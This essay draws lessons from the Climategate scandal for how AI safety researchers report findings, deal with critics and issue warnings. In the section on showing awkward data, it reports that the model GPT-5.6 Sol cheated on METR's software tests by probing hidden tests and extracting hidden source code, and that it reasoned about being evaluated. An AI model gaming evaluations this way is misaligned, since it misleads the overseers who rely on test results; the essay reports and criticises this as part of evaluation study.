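These comparisons are mostly about campaigning and the IPCC. The CRU case suggests narrower lessons about how researchers should behave when their findings matter to a political cause. The table gives the sources for six of them. "Inference" means that the lesson's application to AI safety is based on the facts of the CRU case, not on a published recommendation.

| Lesson | Who drew it about climate science | Who drew it about AI |
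|---|---|---|
| Show the inconvenient data in the headline figure | Russell and colleagues, on the 1999 cover | Inference |
| Release data and code before hostile requests come | The House of Commons committee; Russell and colleagues | Bommasani wants evidence others can replicate; the timing is inference |
| Don't act as gatekeeper against critics | Curry | Competitive Enterprise Institute, about official panels; the rest is inference |
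| Say when one speaks as a researcher and when as a campaigner | Hulme; Pielke | Inference |
| Keep assessment and advocacy in separate bodies | Curry objected to mixing them in the IPCC | United Nations University, in part |
| Don't rest a policy case on consensus alone | Raman and Pearce | Inference; Bommasani leans the other way |

One scandal can't prove any of these lessons. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* criticizes Jeffrey Heninger's report on American environmentalism for leaving out broader anti-science trends among Republicans. Anyone who draws lessons from a single history risks missing broader trends in the same way.

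### Show the data that don't fit

Jones's 1999 cover graph hid the point where tree-ring data stopped matching thermometer readings. AI safety researchers face a similar temptation to hide conflicting results whenever they have to summarize what a model can do in a single number.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had to deal with this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

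METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol put code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | In 40-hour working weeks |
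|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Less than a third of a week |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Nearly two weeks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Nearly seven weeks |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement, but a campaigner could use any of them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. An opponent of new rules could quote that figure as evidence that progress had stalled. But scoring every cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

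The 270-hour figure partly reflects Sol's skill at finding the answers, which is worrying in its own way but isn't the same as doing the engineering. Someone campaigning for a pause would still prefer that figure, and could use it to announce that AI now does seven weeks of skilled work unaided.

The middle figure, 71 hours, may be the most misleading because it looks like a fair compromise. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

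METR made the three figures harder to misuse by reporting them together, because anyone who hears one can find the other two on the same page. The spread also shows that the test could no longer separate ability from cheating, which a single number would have hidden. At least some journalists put this problem in their headlines, including eWeek in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer.

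METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Researchers can admit that a measurement has failed and still draw conclusions from other evidence, but readers should know that some of that evidence came from the company in this case.

METR also found Sol's open misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become *more* worried, since those models might have learned to hide it. A skeptic could object, with some force, that METR could worry about any result. But METR did say that deep access to OpenAI's internal systems would help settle the matter.

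Researchers who show awkward data risk having it misused. RealClimate (2009) called leaving the later tree-ring data out of the plot "completely appropriate", which doesn't answer Russell's complaint that nobody told the readers. Raman and Pearce report that when the climate scientist Tamsin Edwards started a blog about the uncertainties in climate models, some climate scientists and communication professionals criticized her because they feared that people would misuse what she wrote. In the LessWrong discussion *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, one contributor agreed that ideologues would exploit an IPCC retraction for years, but still favored honesty.

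The comparison with tree rings fails in one respect, because a model, unlike a tree, can react to being measured. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation itself. A model may behave differently because it has detected the test, and charting the results more honestly can't correct for that.

### Publish before anyone demands it

The CRU released a list of weather stations only after an appeal, and lost a great deal of trust over data that turned out to support its results. *'Show Your Working'* (Hulme and Ravetz, 2009) lists sharing data, admitting errors and being open about funders among the practices climate science might need to earn trust.

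People may distrust an AI evaluation if nobody outside the team can see how the score was produced. METR believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so anyone checking the 11.3-hour figure would want to see them. A sensible practice is to publish the prompts, the scoring code and a sample of the model's attempts with the result, and to list whatever is missing and why. Researchers who wait until a hostile blogger asks for this material will look as if they gave in.

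Unlike most climate data, a test question for AI models can become less useful once it is published. It can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then have learned the answer. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep most of their questions private, but they could still publish a few examples and let an independent auditor inspect the rest.

Openness can also expose researchers to harassment. RealClimate (2016) published advice from the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which was offering scientists free legal consultations and hosting a symposium on how opponents had used open-records laws to attack them. It helps to distinguish data from correspondence, because others need the data and code to check a result but seldom need a researcher's private mail.

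The biggest difference is that freedom-of-information law eventually forced the CRU to answer, and no similar law applies to most AI companies. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change any of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, opened with a similar notice.

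An evaluator can disclose only what its contract allows, but it can at least publish the terms that limit it, as METR did. Jones also cited confidentiality agreements, but his critics had to file requests to find out what was in them.

### Don't shut critics out

Jones promised to keep two papers he disliked out of an IPCC report. Curry listed "tribalism that excluded skeptics" among the concerns that had reduced the IPCC's credibility. The Competitive Enterprise Institute reports similar complaints that pressure to conform pushed skeptical views aside, and it fears that an AI panel would repeat this.

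In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that climate change denial dangerously delayed government action, so people should call out "AI risk denialism" wherever they see it. He adds that AI may leave less room for error, because the climate warms by only a few degrees over a century.

This argument deserves consideration because organized denial did delay climate policy. But the paper quotes a definition of AI risk skeptics as people who dismiss or doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". People mostly join that community because they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement is weak evidence. Calling an outsider who disagrees a "denier" wrongly suggests that research has settled the question.

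AI safety researchers can learn more from critics by asking which claim each one rejects. Hulme (2013), in *After Climategate … Never the Same*, separates four kinds of climate skepticism: about whether the climate is changing, whether humans are the main cause, whether the effects will be catastrophic, and whether the usual policies are right. Critics of AI safety differ similarly. One may doubt that AI is improving as fast as test results suggest. Another may accept the results but doubt that they point to a catastrophe. A third may fear a catastrophe but think a particular bill would make things worse. Researchers who treat all three as enemies will miss what each gets right.

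4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* gives an example from environmental politics, in which scientists concentrated on the errors of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy, and neglected the larger argument about what sort of world people want. Being right about every error would not have been enough to answer him.

Replying to critics takes time, and some critics only want to waste it. A small research team can't answer everybody, but it can answer each serious objection once, in public, and refer later critics to that reply. It can also leave decisions about publishing or funding a critic's work to people whose own work isn't being criticized.

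Journals matter less as gatekeepers in AI safety than they did in climate science. According to Bommasani, even the International AI Safety Report doesn't require its sources to be peer-reviewed, and relies on its expert authors to judge the sources' quality. A critic of AI safety research can publish easily but may struggle to get access to the models. OpenAI gave METR a version of its model Sol without the usual restrictions, along with the raw text of the model's reasoning. A skeptic who thinks METR misread that text can't check it. Companies that want people to believe outside evaluations could give the same access to at least one team that doubts that the models are dangerous.

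### Say who is speaking

In the CRU emails, the clearest failure to separate science from personal views was the 1997 statement on emission cuts, which Wigley thought borrowed the IPCC's authority. Physics Today's *How to talk about climate change with politicians* argues that scientists who aren't clear about the difference let their professional standing "unduly support" their personal views, which can damage science and weaken democracy.

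An AI safety researcher could make clear when she is reporting findings and when she is campaigning. Asked about Sol, she might say that METR's estimates ran from 11 hours to over 270 and that none was reliable. She could then add that, as a campaigner, she would delay such models until somebody can measure them properly. A listener who thinks delay would hold back useful medicines can accept the first statement and dispute the second.

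This may make her less credible to people who don't share her values, and a reporter may quote only the second statement. "I want a delay" also sounds weaker than "the evidence demands a delay".

The two roles don't fully describe researchers who work for AI companies, some of whom own shares in their employers. De Freitas accused the CRU of having a stake in climate funding, but nobody there owned stock whose value could rise with a dramatic statement. A company researcher should therefore also say who employs her, whether she holds shares, and whether her employer approved the text. Hulme and Ravetz called for openness about funders, but extending that to shares and company approval is an inference.

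These disclosures would help listeners notice which of her statements serve her employer, but they wouldn't show whether she is right. A warning that hurts her own company deserves extra attention.

### Let different people assess and campaign

Jones and Briffa helped write IPCC chapters that assessed research in their own fields. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. United Nations University recommends that scientific consensus bodies stay independent and "avoid prescriptive policymaking", but still produce work that decision-makers can use.

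Bommasani describes how the IPCC tries to do both. It calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and it requires authors to declare conflicts of interest at the start. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus.

A stricter rule for AI would bar the chair and lead authors of an official assessment from campaigning for particular laws during their term, and bar anyone from writing the passage that judges their own work. McKitrick suggested something like the second part for climate data. The first part is an inference, and it could backfire. AI safety is a small field, and some of its best-known experts would rather give up an official post than stop campaigning, so an assessment might end up with less knowledgeable authors who merely look neutral.

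Separation can also lead an assessment body to stay silent when campaigners misquote its work. Raman and Pearce describe how activists came to say that the world had only 12 years to stop catastrophic climate change, after a *Guardian* story about a 2018 IPCC report first made the claim prominent. Some climate scientists criticized this reading of the report, but the IPCC did not comment publicly. It could have corrected the claim without supporting or opposing any policy. An AI assessment body would need to be willing to correct exaggerations even when they help a cause its authors support.

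An AI assessment that kept campaigners out would still depend on AI companies, which supply the models, much of the data and many of the experts. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organize the search for consensus. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that company researchers help lead it, but thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage the problem. This is plausible because he wants the conference to consider technical questions, such as which tests of AI are valid, rather than whether to regulate. But companies also have a strong interest in which tests people accept.

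### Don't rest the case on agreement

Raman and Pearce traced the scandal partly to the habit of basing climate policy on scientific consensus. Advocates of AI regulation would repeat the mistake if they relied mainly on open letters and how many famous people signed them.

Bommasani thinks AI policy needs more consensus, by which he means agreement that researchers reach after long argument over evidence, with any remaining dissent on record. That kind of consensus is a better guide than a petition. But he concedes that AI experts disagree immensely, and that seeking consensus can exclude or downplay extreme possibilities because people agree more easily on the expected outcome. Both points weaken the case for relying on consensus. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that published only what everyone accepted would say the least about the danger that most worries safety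 researchers.

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests looking instead for preparations that would hold up whichever scenario turns out to be right. Better ways of measuring AI, which Bommasani also mentions, are a good candidate. A better test would have calmed people down if Sol's true horizon was 11 hours, and justifiably alarmed them if it was 270. People who expect opposite results can therefore support building the same test.

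A policy can also have more than one argument for it. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people were worried about job losses and 27% about AI that escapes human control. The essay concludes that climate campaigners neglected everyday concerns for too long. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could appeal to both groups, and there would still be a reason for it if one of the fears proved groundless.

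However, measures that suit everybody tend to be weak. A researcher who expects AI to kill most people within a few years will not be satisfied with better tests, and has no reason to pretend otherwise. She can argue for stronger measures and present her judgment of the risk as her own, without claiming that her field agrees.

### Disagreement, dangerous results and short deadlines

Climate scientists had time to build their consensus. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* starts the story with meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, which led to the creation of the IPCC in 1988. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It isn't clear whether any meeting on AI has played the same role as those in Villach yet.

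Expectations about AI currently differ enormously. In September 2026, Hinton said Congress had about a year to act before AI gets out of control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argued in 2025 that its economic and social effects would take decades. The last very large survey of researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023, is already old. They asked 2,778 researchers, and the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

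Climate campaigners can truthfully say that scientists agree humans are warming the planet. Experts have not reached a similar agreement that AI will probably kill everyone, but AI campaigners can truthfully say that many experts think the chance is too high to ignore.

Some AI results are also dangerous to publish, unlike the CRU's station list. A detailed account of how to remove a model's safeguards could help somebody misuse the model. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. An advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details. The board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

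That precedent is useful because people outside the two laboratories read the full results and decided whether to publish them. Results are sometimes too dangerous to publish, but a company could also make that claim about something merely embarrassing. Jones's critics could not judge his reasons for refusing to share data, so an AI researcher who withholds a result should name someone independent who has seen it.

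Another difference is that most climate projections take decades to test, whereas AI forecasts can fail within a few years. Climate campaigners faced a similar problem with the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to imagine sudden catastrophe at that temperature, though the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost.

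If nothing dramatic has happened by September 2027, when Hinton's year ends, opponents will quote him, perhaps for as long as skeptics quoted Schneider. The same could happen with Amodei's worry about a botnet. Both men were warning about what could happen, not making firm predictions, but listeners are unlikely to remember the difference.

Researchers can protect themselves by giving a probability and a date, stating exactly what would count as being right, and reporting their misses as prominently as their hits. A single failure doesn't refute a 30% forecast, since such forecasts should fail seven times in ten. But if someone makes twenty of them and none comes true, people should stop listening. Forecasts that can fail quickly also offer an opportunity, because a careful forecaster can build a track record in a few years that would take a climate modeller a career.

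No record can fully settle whether a warning was right if people acted on it. If companies slow down in 2027 and no disaster follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. Campaigners should say in advance what they would expect to see in each case, such as new safeguards stopping attempted attacks if the danger was real.

### The duty to warn

All six lessons require researchers to be more careful, and careful people sometimes say nothing, which also has drawbacks. DeSmog's *Don't Blame the Victims* argues that climate researchers became more politically engaged because a long campaign had attacked and distorted their work, and they couldn't stay silent. DeSmog is an advocacy site, but the campaign was real. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* gives part of the credit for progress on climate to activists and advocates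 who kept going when the problem looked overwhelming and got governments to act.

There is also a moral argument that someone who sees a grave danger others can't see has a stronger duty to speak than an ordinary citizen, particularly if her employer would prefer silence. Researchers at AI companies are often in this position because they see unreleased models and internal incidents. A researcher who kept quiet to protect her reputation for neutrality would be putting that reputation above other people's safety.

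An AI safety researcher who is uncertain about a risk should warn about it accurately rather than keep quiet. This holds even though, as critics usually reply, she might be wrong, and a false alarm can delay useful technology and make people ignore the next warning. If she thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, she can say 5%. Senator Kennedy's remark about a 1% chance suggests that at least some politicians don't need her to sound certain.

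The *Challenger* disaster shows that a fuller account of the evidence can strengthen a warning. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued against launching in cold weather because they feared the rubber seals would fail. Their managers overruled them, and a seal failed the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The discussion had compared only flights on which the seals showed damage, and among those the link with temperature looked weak. The commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, which would have supported the engineers' warning. Seals had shown damage on all four launches at 17°C or below, but on only three of the twenty launches at 19°C or above.

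People who think there is very little time raise a harder objection. If AI could escape control within a year, a researcher might see little reason to protect her field's credibility for the 2030s, and might think that one frightening exaggeration now is worth any later embarrassment.

A safety researcher who exaggerates would have to persuade the people who doubt her, and they are the most likely to check her claims. If she predicts the wrong year but is right about the danger, she will need them to believe her again the year after. And if every worried researcher exaggerates, the public will have no way to tell which warning is accurate. Exaggeration might still work, but it risks the trust that other researchers will need, and she has no right to take that risk for them.

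The duty to warn can also conflict with a contract. If METR had reached a frightening conclusion about Sol and OpenAI had blocked its publication, METR would have had to choose between breaking the agreement and keeping quiet. A better contract would include an exception for grave dangers, agreed before the tests begin, when neither side knows the results.
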